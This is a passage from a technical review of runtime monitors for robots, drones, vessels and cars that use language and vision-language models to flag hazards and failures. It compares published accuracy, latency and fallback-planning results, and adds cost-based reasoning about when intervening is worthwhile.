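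*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives a further example, in which a four-legged robot called ANYmal explored a room under construction. The robot can safely pass a ladder or a person, but if someone is standing on the ladder, a bump could injure them.

Their system, FORTRESS, separates these cases by naming possible harms in advance. A foundation model lists failure modes for the environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model then turns each failure mode $\phi$ and each description $\omega$ of the robot's surroundings into vectors $e_\phi$ and $e_\omega$, and a program computes the distance

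$$d_\phi(\omega)=1-\cos(e_\omega,e_\phi).$$

The program treats $\omega$ as hazardous if this distance is below a threshold $\Delta_\phi$. Engineers set the threshold so that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the descriptions from safe operation are at least that far away. With invented numbers, if $\Delta_\phi$ is 0.60 for "Worker Injury", the program treats a person on a ladder at a distance of 0.52 as hazardous, but not an empty ladder at 0.66. AESOP's fast detector would flag anything far from ordinary scenes, whereas this method flags a new object only if it is also close to a named harm.

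Ganai and colleagues compared the method, using ten failure modes, with prompting a language model directly. They tested both on two sets of synthetic descriptions, one for a boat and one for a road vehicle, and on data from the real ANYmal. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure modes, Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Failure modes, Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
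| Failure modes, OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Prompting o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Prompting o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best embedding model beat every prompted model on each dataset, but the best one differed between datasets, and an engineer would have to choose one beforehand. Voyage AI's embedding model averaged 0.86 over the three datasets and o3-mini averaged 0.84, so the practical advantage in accuracy is small. Naming specific harms helped, since balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.63 when the researchers replaced the ten failure modes with the single word "Safe".

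### From a scene description to a named fallback

AESOP uses a language model, which Sinha and colleagues call the slow reasoner, to judge whether an anomaly matters. Its prompt, like the fast detector's, describes the robot, the current task and the objects in view, so the prompt differs between an air taxi that is landing and one that is flying past the same roof. The prompt also explains the monitor's job and ends with instructions on how to answer, either immediately or after written reasoning.

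The engineers define the possible fallbacks beforehand as recovery regions $\mathcal{X}_R^1,\dots,\mathcal{X}_R^d$. Each region is a set of states in which the machine can remain, because from every state $x$ in the region, some permitted command $u$ leads to a next state $f(x,u)$ that is also in the region. A drone that has landed in a field meets this condition because it can stay there. But the condition covers only the drone's motion and doesn't ensure that the field is free of people, so the language model still has to judge whether the fallback is suitable.

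The model must follow a strict output template, from which a program reads a number

$$y\in\{0,1,\dots,d\}.$$

If $y=0$, the machine continues with its plan. Any other value sends it to the recovery region with that number. In the hardware test, 0 would mean landing on the red box, 1 landing on the blue box and 2 hovering in the holding zone. The planner offers only fallbacks the machine can still reach. This keeps the model from choosing an impossible manoeuvre, but also excludes any good response the engineers didn't list.

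### The air-taxi test

Sinha and colleagues tested the slow reasoner's judgement by giving it anomalies from their air-taxi scenarios and having it choose whether to continue or fall back. Some anomalies were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, while others, such as a fighter jet, required a fallback. A positive here is a dangerous anomaly, which the model flags by choosing to fall back.

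| Model | Chain of thought | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | No | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Llama 2 did little better than chance. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, improved both GPT models. GPT-3.5 Turbo raised fewer alarms, losing about half of its false ones and some true ones. GPT-4 raised more, and the share of dangerous anomalies it missed fell from 35 to 11 per cent. Its false positive rate also rose, from 0.06 to 0.10, although Sinha and colleagues write that chain-of-thought prompting reduces false positives.

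In a simpler warehouse test with obvious hazards, such as a leaking bleach bottle, GPT-4 made no mistakes with or without chain of thought. GPT-3.5 Turbo also caught every hazard, but even with chain of thought it wrongly chose a fallback for 52 per cent of the harmless anomalies.

These scores probably overstate what the same models would achieve on an aircraft. The scenes were text descriptions of at most three objects each, so nothing was blurred, half hidden or missed by an object detector. The researchers also decided which anomalies were dangerous, and the test didn't score whether the model picked the right fallback. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

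The published rates imply that about half of the test anomalies were dangerous, a share that is unlikely in real use. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 anomalies are dangerous, and that GPT-4 with chain of thought makes errors at the same rates as in the test.

| | Fallback | Continue | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 179 | 821 | 1,000 |

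The model catches 89 hazards, misses 11 and triggers a fallback for 90 harmless anomalies. Accuracy is still 0.90, but about half of the fallbacks are needless. Of the 821 cases the model classifies as safe to continue, about 1.3 per cent are hazardous. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a missed hazard would cause.

### When intervening is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that continuing leads to harm. Let $H$ be the loss in that case, over and above what a necessary fallback would have cost, and let $C$ be the cost of a needless fallback. Continuing has an expected cost of $pH$. Intervening costs $C$ if the anomaly turns out to be harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

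$$pH>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H+C}.$$

Suppose a needless diversion costs a delivery company \$20 and landing in a fire costs \$2,000. The drone should then divert whenever the probability of harm exceeds $20/2{,}020$, or about 1 per cent. The anomalies that GPT-4 would classify as harmless have a 1.3 per cent chance of being hazardous, so the drone should divert for those too. Over the 1,000 anomalies, following the model costs \$23,800, mostly because of the 11 missed hazards. Diverting every time costs \$18,000, and never diverting costs \$200,000.

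A model with 90 per cent accuracy can thus be worse than a rule that uses no judgement. Compared with always diverting, following the model avoids 810 needless diversions but allows 11 harms. This is better only if $810C>11H$, which means a harm is less than about 74 times as bad as a needless diversion. The model also has to beat never diverting, which requires $89H>90C$, so a harm must be at least slightly worse than a needless diversion. If only 10 of the 1,000 anomalies are hazardous, the same error rates make the model worth following when a harm is between about 11 and 810 times as bad as a needless diversion. Injuring a person would usually be above both ranges.

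This calculation assumes that the fallback itself is safe. Ganai and colleagues describe a model that advises a drone to avoid a large fire engine by landing in a car park, where the drone could hit people. If every fallback carries an expected harm of $R$, intervening is worthwhile only when

$$p>\frac{C+R}{H+C}.$$

With $R=\$100$, the threshold in the delivery example rises from 1 to about 6 per cent, and the drone should now follow the model's advice on whether to continue or divert. That advice has become useful, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed, because diverting every time is no longer a cheap way to be safe. The threshold falls if the drone can instead hover for a few seconds and look again. Hovering costs little and is often low-risk, so even a small probability of harm justifies it.

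AESOP has no explicit model for weighing missed hazards against needless fallbacks. The language model and the engineers' wording of the prompt determine that balance.

### Choosing a manoeuvre for a vessel

The air-taxi test offered only two answers. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a finer choice in *Foundation models on the bridge*, where a VLM picks a path for a five-metre research ferry in a harbour. Their system, Semantic Lookout, covers the time from an alert until a human operator on shore takes control. Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization would require that the operator can override the ship's navigation at any time and approves every change to the voyage plan, so the VLM chooses one short manoeuvre without changing the plan.

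When the alert occurs, a program takes a single image from the forward camera, identifies the pixels that show water and draws straight paths ahead of the vessel. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything other than water. Up to 15 numbered paths remain on the picture, and the number 0 means holding position. The VLM receives this picture and a prompt, and returns a short description of the scene, its implications, a manoeuvre in words, a path number and a confidence value. If the program can't read the answer, the vessel holds position.

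The researchers used 40 scenes, ten of each of four types: a flag that warns of divers, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The first two types were real images. For the other two, an image model edited the hazard into pictures taken from the vessel. At least 11 people rated each scene by marking every acceptable option and choosing one as the best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of the raters marked it. Up to three options could count as best. Each had to be acceptable and to have "best" votes from at least a quarter of the raters, and at least half as many of those votes as the leading option.

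Each VLM answered three times per scene, and the system held position if no option received at least two votes. GPT-5 performed best, at its low reasoning setting. The table compares it with two rules that do not depend on what the scene means.

| | GPT-5, low reasoning | Always hold position | Always take the rightmost path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fire, acceptable (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver flag, acceptable (of 10) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
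| Person in the water, acceptable (of 10) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Sign, acceptable (of 10) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All scenes, acceptable (of 40) | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| All scenes, among the best (of 40) | 19 | 15 | 5 |

GPT-5 agreed with people more often than either rule did and was the only one of the three to do reasonably well on both flags and signs. But the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its acceptable choices is 52 to 80 per cent, which overlaps the interval of 35 to 65 per cent for always taking the rightmost path. GPT-5 at this setting was also the best of 21 model settings on these scenes, so its result is probably somewhat inflated. With a person in the water, when a mistake could be fatal, its choice was acceptable in only half of the scenes.

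The models described the scenes better than they chose paths. Christensen and colleagues scored the written answers from 0 to 1, with half of the weight on recognising the hazard and a quarter each on its implications and the proposed action. GPT-5 reached 0.87 at its two highest reasoning settings, and the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.83. Yet GPT-4.1's path choices were acceptable exactly as often as those of the hold-position rule in every type of scene, which suggests that it nearly always held position. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the manoeuvre is any good. (The judge that scored the answers was itself a GPT-5 model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, although it wasn't told which company's model had written each answer.)

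Many errors began with small or unfamiliar cues. Sixty-four per cent of answers about diver flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of the test, compared with 1 per cent of answers about fires. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy. Some still advised slowing down and keeping clear, which sounds sensible but would apply to almost any harbour scene.

For the fire scenes, the researchers also simulated how each choice would change the vessel's distance from the flames. After 60 seconds at one knot, GPT-5's choices increased the distance by 3.5 metres on average, while keeping course reduced it by 4.3 metres and taking the rightmost path reduced it by 2.9. However, one scene with a gain of 19.5 metres raised GPT-5's average, and the other nine averaged less than 2 metres.

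The system also ran five times on the real ferry, with a diver flag as the hazard. The researchers triggered the alert by hand. In the published example, the VLM recognised the flag and chose a path away from it. The operator then took control and steered to the dock. This shows that the parts work together on the water. But all 40 test scenes and all five runs contained a hazard, so the study doesn't measure how often a VLM would interrupt a voyage for something harmless.

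### Who decides what counts as hazardous

Christensen and colleagues used human ratings because they doubted that these scenes had a single correct answer. One camera view leaves out part of the situation, and choosing what to do also involves value judgements. Better sensors might show whether divers are near the flag, which affects $p$ in the cost rule. But they can't determine how long a ferry should delay its passengers to stay further from possible divers, because that is a value judgement about $H$ and $C$.

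Designers can decide in advance which anomalies matter and how the robot should respond. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a program searches descriptions of the camera view for set keywords and looks up the response in a table. A firearm triggers a siren and a notification. The robot reports a spill and steers around it, and it plans a new path when it finds an obstruction. Anyone can inspect the table and object to an entry. But the robot treats a scene as normal if the description contains none of the keywords, so it misses hazards that nobody anticipated.

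A general severity scale covers more cases. *CAVE* (2025) prompts a VLM to rate an anomaly's consequences from 1 to 5, and uses a separate prompt to rate how surprising the anomaly is. A paving tile of a different colour is a 1 for consequences, a crooked but readable sign is a 3, and a worker using a circular saw without protective gear is a 5. But the scale doesn't account for what the machine is doing. The unprotected worker is serious for a robot that inspects building sites, but gives a drone passing high overhead no reason to change course.

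Ratings by a group of people can take the task into account, but the result depends on who votes. With 11 raters and a 60 per cent threshold, a path counts as acceptable if seven approve it. If the other four were the only divers in the group, their objections would probably deserve more weight than the count gives them.

An engineer who rewords a prompt can also change how a vessel trades delay against risk, without anyone discussing that value judgement. Christensen and colleagues compared a cautious prompt, which told the model to hold position when uncertain, with one that told it to choose a path whenever any was clearly safe. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, chose one of the raters' best options 40 per cent of the time with the cautious prompt and 25 per cent with the other.

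Having the model estimate $p$ and letting people set $H$ and $C$ openly would be more transparent. The operator shouldn't set them alone, because a delivery company pays for every needless diversion, while a person under the drone bears much of the harm if it lands in the wrong place. A regulator could require a minimum value for $H$ wherever bystanders are at risk. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, which neither the air-taxi test nor the ferry study checked.

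## Judging what the machine does

A car on a freeway should not brake for a stop sign printed on a billboard. A monitor that examines only the scene cannot distinguish a car that brakes from one that correctly drives past, because the scene is the same in both cases. The monitor also needs information about what the car did.

Adejumo and colleagues call this action-conditioned monitoring. They label each pair of scene and action by whether the action was appropriate for the scene. A charged fire hose lying across a lane is the opposite of the billboard case, because it can look like flat debris but the car should stop. The delivery drone could face both problems. It should land if someone has painted a picture of a drone on the landing pad, but divert if a real drone is parked there.

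### An expectation formed before the outcome

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor first determines what the car should do. A VLM, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, receives 2.5 seconds of video ending 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip. Most clips last five seconds, so the model usually sees the first half. It then chooses the action that the scene requires, $\hat e$, from "continue", "slow", "stop" and "wait". Hiding the outcome matters because a model that sees the car brake might assume the car had a reason to brake.

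The next stage compares this expectation with the car's motion. A program estimates speed and heading from the video, assigns the motion to a class $c$ and describes it in words. The monitor flags the behaviour if $c$ is not in $\mathcal{M}(\hat e)$, the set of motions compatible with the expected action:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\notin\mathcal{M}(\hat e)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

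| Expected action $\hat e$ | Compatible motion $\mathcal{M}(\hat e)$ |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued, slowed |
| Stop | Stopped, waited |
| Wait | Waited |

In the published billboard example, the model identifies the red octagon as only a picture and outputs that the car should keep its speed. The motion description then shows the car slowing from about 45 mph to a complete stop. The monitor flags the stop because "stopped" is incompatible with "continue". The rule is coarse, though. If the car had braked hard for the billboard and then driven on, its motion could have counted as "slowed", which the rule accepts.

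The VLM also carries out the comparison, and it was right in 180 of the 181 cases in which its expectation was acceptable. Ordinary code could do this step without errors, since the rule fully determines the answer. How the motion was described mattered more. On 80 development clips, the monitor was right 54 times when it received raw speeds and headings along with the rule, and 67 times when it received a description in words. With a good description, the result depends almost entirely on whether the model expects the right action.

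### Needless stops and missed hazards

Adejumo and colleagues wrote 112 scenarios, each with an appropriate and an inappropriate response, and based 42 of them on documented incidents. They generated the videos with Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios and compared the monitor with the same VLM judging the whole video in one step.

| | One stage, video only | Two stages |
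|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Recall: share of inappropriate behaviour flagged | 0.536 | 0.773 |
| Specificity: share of appropriate behaviour accepted | 0.928 | 0.880 |
| Inappropriate behaviour missed (of 110) | 51 | 25 |
| False alarms (of 125) | 9 | 15 |

The two-stage monitor missed half as many mistakes as the baseline but raised six more false alarms. Unlike the baseline, it received an explicit description of the motion, applied a fixed rule and reasoned in two steps, so it isn't clear which of these differences helped.

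The monitor was also much better at catching one kind of mistake than the other. The published breakdown is for a variant that used an annotated decision time for each clip instead of the fixed cut-off, with almost the same overall accuracy (82.1 per cent). It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions (recall 0.929) but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard (recall 0.475). Needless braking can also cause a crash, but a monitor that misses more than half of the failures to react is a weak safeguard.

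A simple bias toward "continue" could produce this pattern. If the VLM always expected "continue", the monitor would flag every needless stop and never flag an ignored hazard. The prompt may push the model slightly toward that answer, because it contains an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them. Adejumo and colleagues used the same 235 clips to choose the wording of that instruction from more than 30 versions, so accuracy on new clips would probably be lower.

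The small number of scenario families is another weakness. Half of the two-stage monitor's 42 errors came from one family, a set of 31 clips of scenes with a mural. The monitor was right on 10 of those clips, while the simpler baseline was right on 19. A different choice of families could therefore have changed the comparison considerably.

All the footage is synthetic, so the test doesn't measure performance on real roads. The appropriate and inappropriate versions of a scenario are separate videos, so they may differ in appearance as well as in the car's behaviour. The fixed cut-off also depends on knowing in advance when the clip will end, so a monitor in a moving car would need some other trigger for forming an expectation.

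The median response time in the annotated variant was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 45 mph travels more than 900 metres in that time, so the method in its present form is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to preventing mistakes during a drive.

### Whether a robot is making progress

The right action is often easier to define for a robot arm, because someone has given it a task. A VLM can then judge whether the robot is making progress or has failed. Sentinel, the monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, is an early example. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, designed it to address a weakness of their action-consistency check, STAC, which can miss failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent. For example, the robot may stall, drift away from the object or put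 something in the wrong place.

Sentinel therefore runs a VLM alongside STAC. The VLM receives frames from the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The two times help it tell a slow robot from a stuck one. The VLM reasons in writing and then answers "ok" or "failure".

Giving the model video instead of a single image made a large difference. In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, GPT-4o with one image flagged every run, including the successful ones. With video, it caught 77 per cent of the failures and accepted 91 per cent of the successes.

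The same task shows how judging progress can distinguish failure from unfamiliar input. When Agia and colleagues changed the size and shape of the box, the robots still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three detectors based on embedding distance flagged all of these successes. GPT-4o with video accepted 95 per cent of them and caught 69 per cent of the failures. STAC accepted 93 per cent of the successes and caught 99 per cent of the failures, so a VLM wasn't necessary there.

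It was more useful when the changed conditions mostly caused calm failures. There, STAC alone caught 44 per cent of failures, while the full Sentinel caught 93 per cent, with a reported 7 per cent increase in the false positive rate. On a real robot pushing a chair, GPT-4o caught nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successful runs, while Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. With so few runs, one different outcome would change the detection rate or the false positive rate by 10 percentage points.

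GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds to respond on average. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a robot that has stalled rarely needs urgent help. However, a failure can be urgent even when the robot is moving smoothly. If a drone descends steadily onto burning debris, its plans are consistent, so STAC would probably not flag the failure, and the VLM might not respond until after the drone has landed.

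### Training a judge on failures

The VLM in Sentinel is zero-shot, but researchers have also trained VLMs on examples of failure. They usually have to manufacture these examples because most robot datasets contain mainly successes. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) altered successful simulated runs to make them fail in seven ways, including having the gripper fail to close, lose its grip, turn to the wrong angle or pick up the wrong object. They used the resulting 49,000 pairs of images and questions to train a VLM that judges whether a step succeeded and, if not, explains why.

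On RoboFail, a set of real robot failures, AHA, which was trained on thousands of examples, judged success or failure correctly in 64 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 55 per cent zero-shot and 57 per cent with five examples in its prompt. In a simulator not used in AHA's training, AHA scored 100 per cent and zero-shot GPT-4o 69 per cent, but five examples raised GPT-4o's score to 97 per cent, almost as high as AHA's.

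These scores may provide little information about false alarms. Some of the other models scored close to zero, even though the question was yes-or-no. Either they didn't answer in the required form, or nearly all the correct answers were "no". In the second case, a model that always answered "no", reporting a failure every time, would have scored close to 100 per cent.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained their model on a balanced set of about 36,000 successes and failures from simulation and real robots. They couldn't alter what a real robot had done in a recording, so they often changed the instruction instead. A video of a robot putting a spoon in a bowl becomes a failure if the instruction is to put the spoon beside the bowl.

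Guardian checks a written plan against a picture of the scene before the robot moves, and compares pictures taken before and after each step to judge whether the step succeeded. The table shows accuracy on three sets of real-world images that Guardian was not trained on. Pacaud and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason2, an NVIDIA VLM for reasoning about the physical world, both as released and after training on Guardian's data.

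| Test (number of examples) | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Cosmos-Reason2, as released | Cosmos-Reason2, trained | Guardian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoboFail, steps (153) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RoboFail, plans (30) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| UR5-Fail, steps (140) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| UR5-Fail, plans (140) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| RoboVQA, steps (357) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

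Across all 820 examples, Guardian's accuracy is about 84 per cent and GPT-4o's is about 79 per cent. On RoboFail's plans, their scores differ by a single example. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, was the only large general-purpose model in the comparison, so the result doesn't settle whether a specialised model still has an advantage over newer general-purpose models.

Training made a bigger difference to InternVL3-8B, the small model on which Pacaud and colleagues built Guardian. Its average accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.78 on RoboFail, from 0.73 to 0.83 on UR5-Fail and from 0.75 to 0.85 on RoboVQA. But training on simulated failures alone reduced its accuracy on RoboVQA to 0.66.

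How researchers present the images and the question can matter as much as training. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on RoboFail's steps in the Guardian test but only 0.55 on RoboFail in the AHA test, perhaps partly because Duan and colleagues combined all the frames into one large image. When Pacaud and colleagues combined Guardian's images in the same way, its accuracy on steps fell from 0.83 to 0.74 across their test sets. When they replaced their own prompt for GPT-4o with Sentinel's style of questioning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RoboVQA fell from 0.79 to 0.66. These differences are larger than GPT-4o's deficit to Guardian on any row of the table.

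Adejumo and colleagues also tried training their driving monitor on examples, which made it worse. They fine-tuned the stage that predicts the required action, and its accuracy on groups of scenes it hadn't encountered was 73 to 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the zero-shot version. When the training and test clips were variants of the same scenarios, accuracy was 94 per cent. The model had learned little that carried over to other scenarios, but a test that used only variants of the training scenarios would have made the training appear successful.

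### Errors of perception and their effect on the robot

Pacaud and colleagues analysed Guardian's mistakes on four of their test sets. Guardian accepted 91 per cent of successful steps and caught 76 per cent of failed ones. It caught 96 per cent of failures in which nothing in the scene had changed, but only 61 per cent of those in which the robot moved the right object and left it in the wrong place or condition. In one example, Guardian detected that the robot had moved a pot to the correct burner but missed that the pot was above the burner, when the instruction required it to be below.

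Guardian writes out its reasoning, so a person could check where each error began. In a review of 300 examples, 68 to 93 per cent of the errors, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the images. The rest began with a wrong conclusion from an accurate description. The final answer always agreed with the written reasoning, which makes the reasoning useful for finding errors. But an operator can't tell from a consistent explanation whether it describes the scene correctly.

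Pacaud and colleagues tested whether these judgements help a robot by using them to decide when a real arm should try again. The arm put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. When the VLM reported a failure, the system used the VLM's explanation to make a new plan, with up to three retries. In half of the runs, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. The table shows the total number of successful runs across the three tasks.

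| Model checking the robot's work | Normal runs (60) | Disturbed runs (60) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, not trained on failures | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained model raised the success rate in runs where someone had interfered but lowered it in normal runs. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's poor ability to distinguish success from failure. On these counts, using it would raise overall success only if people disturbed more than about 27 per cent of runs. The loss of six normal runs could partly be chance, and in simulation the same model raised success slightly, from 45 to 49 per cent. Guardian raised success in simulation to 54 per cent and did best in both conditions on the real robot.

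This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures for training on failures, because it measures completed tasks. But it compares Guardian with a small untrained model, and a robot trial with a much larger zero-shot model could have a different result.

### Recognising a failure and predicting one

Comparing pictures from before and after a step can only reveal a failure that has already happened. That is good enough if the robot can pick up a fallen cup and try again, but not if it has dropped a glass. Sentinel has a similar limitation because Agia and colleagues designed it to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Guardian checks the written plan before the robot moves, but this check can't reveal that the gripper will later slip.

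The driving monitor could in principle warn earlier. Its expectation doesn't depend on the outcome, so a program could compare it with the car's planned path. Adejumo and colleagues mention this possibility but haven't tested it.

ReAP predicts the result of an action before the robot carries it out. It is not a VLM. Liu and colleagues trained small networks on features from the vision model DINOv2, using both successful and failed runs. One network, the detector, compresses the current camera images into a vector $z_t$ and converts this into a risk between 0 and 1. Another network, the predictor, estimates what the vector will be after the robot's next $H$ proposed actions, $A_t$. In simplified form,

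$$\hat z_{t+H}=z_t+g(z_t,A_t),$$

where $g$ is the change that the network has learned to predict. The detector then converts $\hat z_{t+H}$ into a risk in the same way as it does for a real observation. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

Liu and colleagues needed only the final outcome of each run for training. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run of $T$ steps, it rises steadily with each step $t$ as $t/(T-1)$, which is only a rough guide to when the run went wrong.

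With the robot controller OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, the detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.744. Adding the predictor raised this to 0.770. It also brought the average first alarm forward from 45 to 33 per cent of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100 per cent. Replacing the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task lowered the predictor's own balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665, which shows that the predictor uses the proposed actions.

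The researchers also used a VLM to estimate roughly when each failure began. ReAP's alarms came before that point by an average of 8 per cent of the run, counting only failures it detected. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so the lead was about 43 steps. For OpenVLA, however, the predictor forecasts only one step ahead, so most of the lead must come from recognising early signs of trouble rather than simulating an action's distant consequences.

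A method can also warn early by raising too many alarms. With $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, an older method called Diff-DAgger caught 99 per cent of failures and warned even earlier than ReAP. However, its balanced accuracy was only 0.531, because it also flagged most of the successful runs.

ReAP's results also show that recognising a failure doesn't always require a large VLM. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM Robometer on the same OpenVLA runs, and its balanced accuracy was 0.739, slightly below that of ReAP's small detector. But ReAP depends on having examples of similar tasks. When the researchers trained it on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, its balanced accuracy was 0.677, and the best of the other monitors reached 0.661. The test didn't include a zero-shot VLM, although broad pretraining might help most on new tasks.

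On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.804 across the tasks of folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting the robot act on them, so it isn't known how many failures a warning would have prevented.

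## Latency and fallback plans

A correct verdict is useless if it arrives too late for the machine to act on it. A drone that starts its final descent 20 metres above a burning pad and sinks at 2 metres per second touches down after 10 seconds. In 2024, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting took an average of 18.9 seconds to judge a scene for AESOP, so its advice to divert would have come almost 9 seconds after the landing.

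### Distance travelled while waiting

Sinha and colleagues timed AESOP's parts on a small onboard computer, which sent the GPT queries to the cloud. The table converts the average times into the distance a car covers at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

| Step | Mean time (s) | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| List the objects and embed the scene (MPNet) | 0.053 | 0.8 m |
| List the objects and embed the scene (Mistral) | 0.35 | 5 m |
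| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 3.10 | 47 m |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 18.88 | 283 m |

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 3 seconds and 22.5 metres, before GPT-3.5 Turbo would return a response. If the car brakes fully at every alarm, it does not depend on the slow model in an emergency, but it also stops for every false alarm, which is dangerous on a freeway.

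Newer models respond faster, but there is still a delay. In tests that Ganai and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o took 0.49 seconds to answer whether a scene was safe. The reasoning models o4-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem before they answer, took 2.68 and 3.23 seconds. A system moving at 15 metres per second would travel about 7, 40 and 48 metres in those times.

### Recovery plans with a shared beginning

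AESOP's planner handles the delay by making sure the drone can still reach its fallbacks when the answer comes. It uses model predictive control, planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out only the first command, and then planning again from the new position.

A fallback plan must account for the time spent waiting for a verdict. For example, a drone flying at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. One fallback is to hover in a holding zone whose far edge is 9 metres ahead. If the drone waits 1.5 seconds for a verdict at full speed, it covers 6 metres and has only 3 left, which is too short to stop in the zone. If it instead slows at 1 metre per second squared during the wait, it covers about 4.9 metres and its speed drops to 2.5 metres per second. It then needs 1.6 of the remaining 4.1 metres to stop.

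With several fallbacks, the drone does not know during the wait which one the language model will choose. Its commands in that time have to suit all of them. At each time step $t$, AESOP therefore computes one nominal plan, numbered 0, and one recovery plan for each fallback $i$ in a set $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & C(x^0,u^0)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i_{t+T+1}\in\mathcal{X}_R^i && \text{for } i\in\mathcal{Y}\\
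& u^i_t=u^0_t && \text{for } i\in\mathcal{Y}\\
& u^i_{t:t+K}=u^j_{t:t+K} && \text{for } i,j\in\mathcal{Y}
\end{aligned}$$

$x$ stands for states and $u$ for commands, $C$ measures how well the nominal plan serves the delivery, and $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. $K$ is the longest time, in steps, that the language model may take to return its verdict. The first constraint requires each recovery plan to end in its recovery region $\mathcal{X}_R^i$. The second requires every recovery plan to begin with the same command as the nominal plan. The third keeps the recovery plans identical until the verdict is due, after which they branch. All plans must also follow the drone's dynamics and stay within its limits on position, speed and commands.

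The planner then works as follows:

1. In normal flight, it solves this problem, sends the first command and solves the problem again at the next step. It may change the set of fallbacks as the drone moves.
2. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the planner fixes the current set of fallbacks. The language model receives the observation and this set.
3. While the model is working, the planner shortens both horizons by one at every step. After $k$ steps, the recovery plans still share $K-k$ steps and have $T-k$ steps left in total.
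4. If the model picks a fallback, the planner drops the others and completes that plan. If the model decides that the anomaly is harmless, normal flight resumes.

In practice, the drone usually slows down during the third stage, because a slower drone can reach more places. In the hardware test with the unfamiliar keyboard, it slowed after the alarm and sped up again once the language model had cleared it to land. A false alarm therefore delays the delivery by a few seconds instead of making the drone abandon it.

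### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this procedure. It assumes that the planning problem has a solution for at least one set of fallbacks at the start, and that the language model always answers within $K$ steps. Then:

- the drone never breaks its limits on states and commands
- at every moment, at least one fallback is reachable
- if the model chooses fallback $y$ after an alarm at time $t_{\text{anom}}$, the drone is in region $\mathcal{X}_R^y$ from time $t_{\text{anom}}+T+1$ onwards

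The proof shows that if a valid plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next, and therefore throughout the rest of the flight. In normal flight, the planner can take the unused part of the old recovery plan and add one more step, which is always possible because a recovery region is defined as a place where the machine can remain. During the wait, the horizons shrink, so the rest of the old plan is still valid without an extra step.

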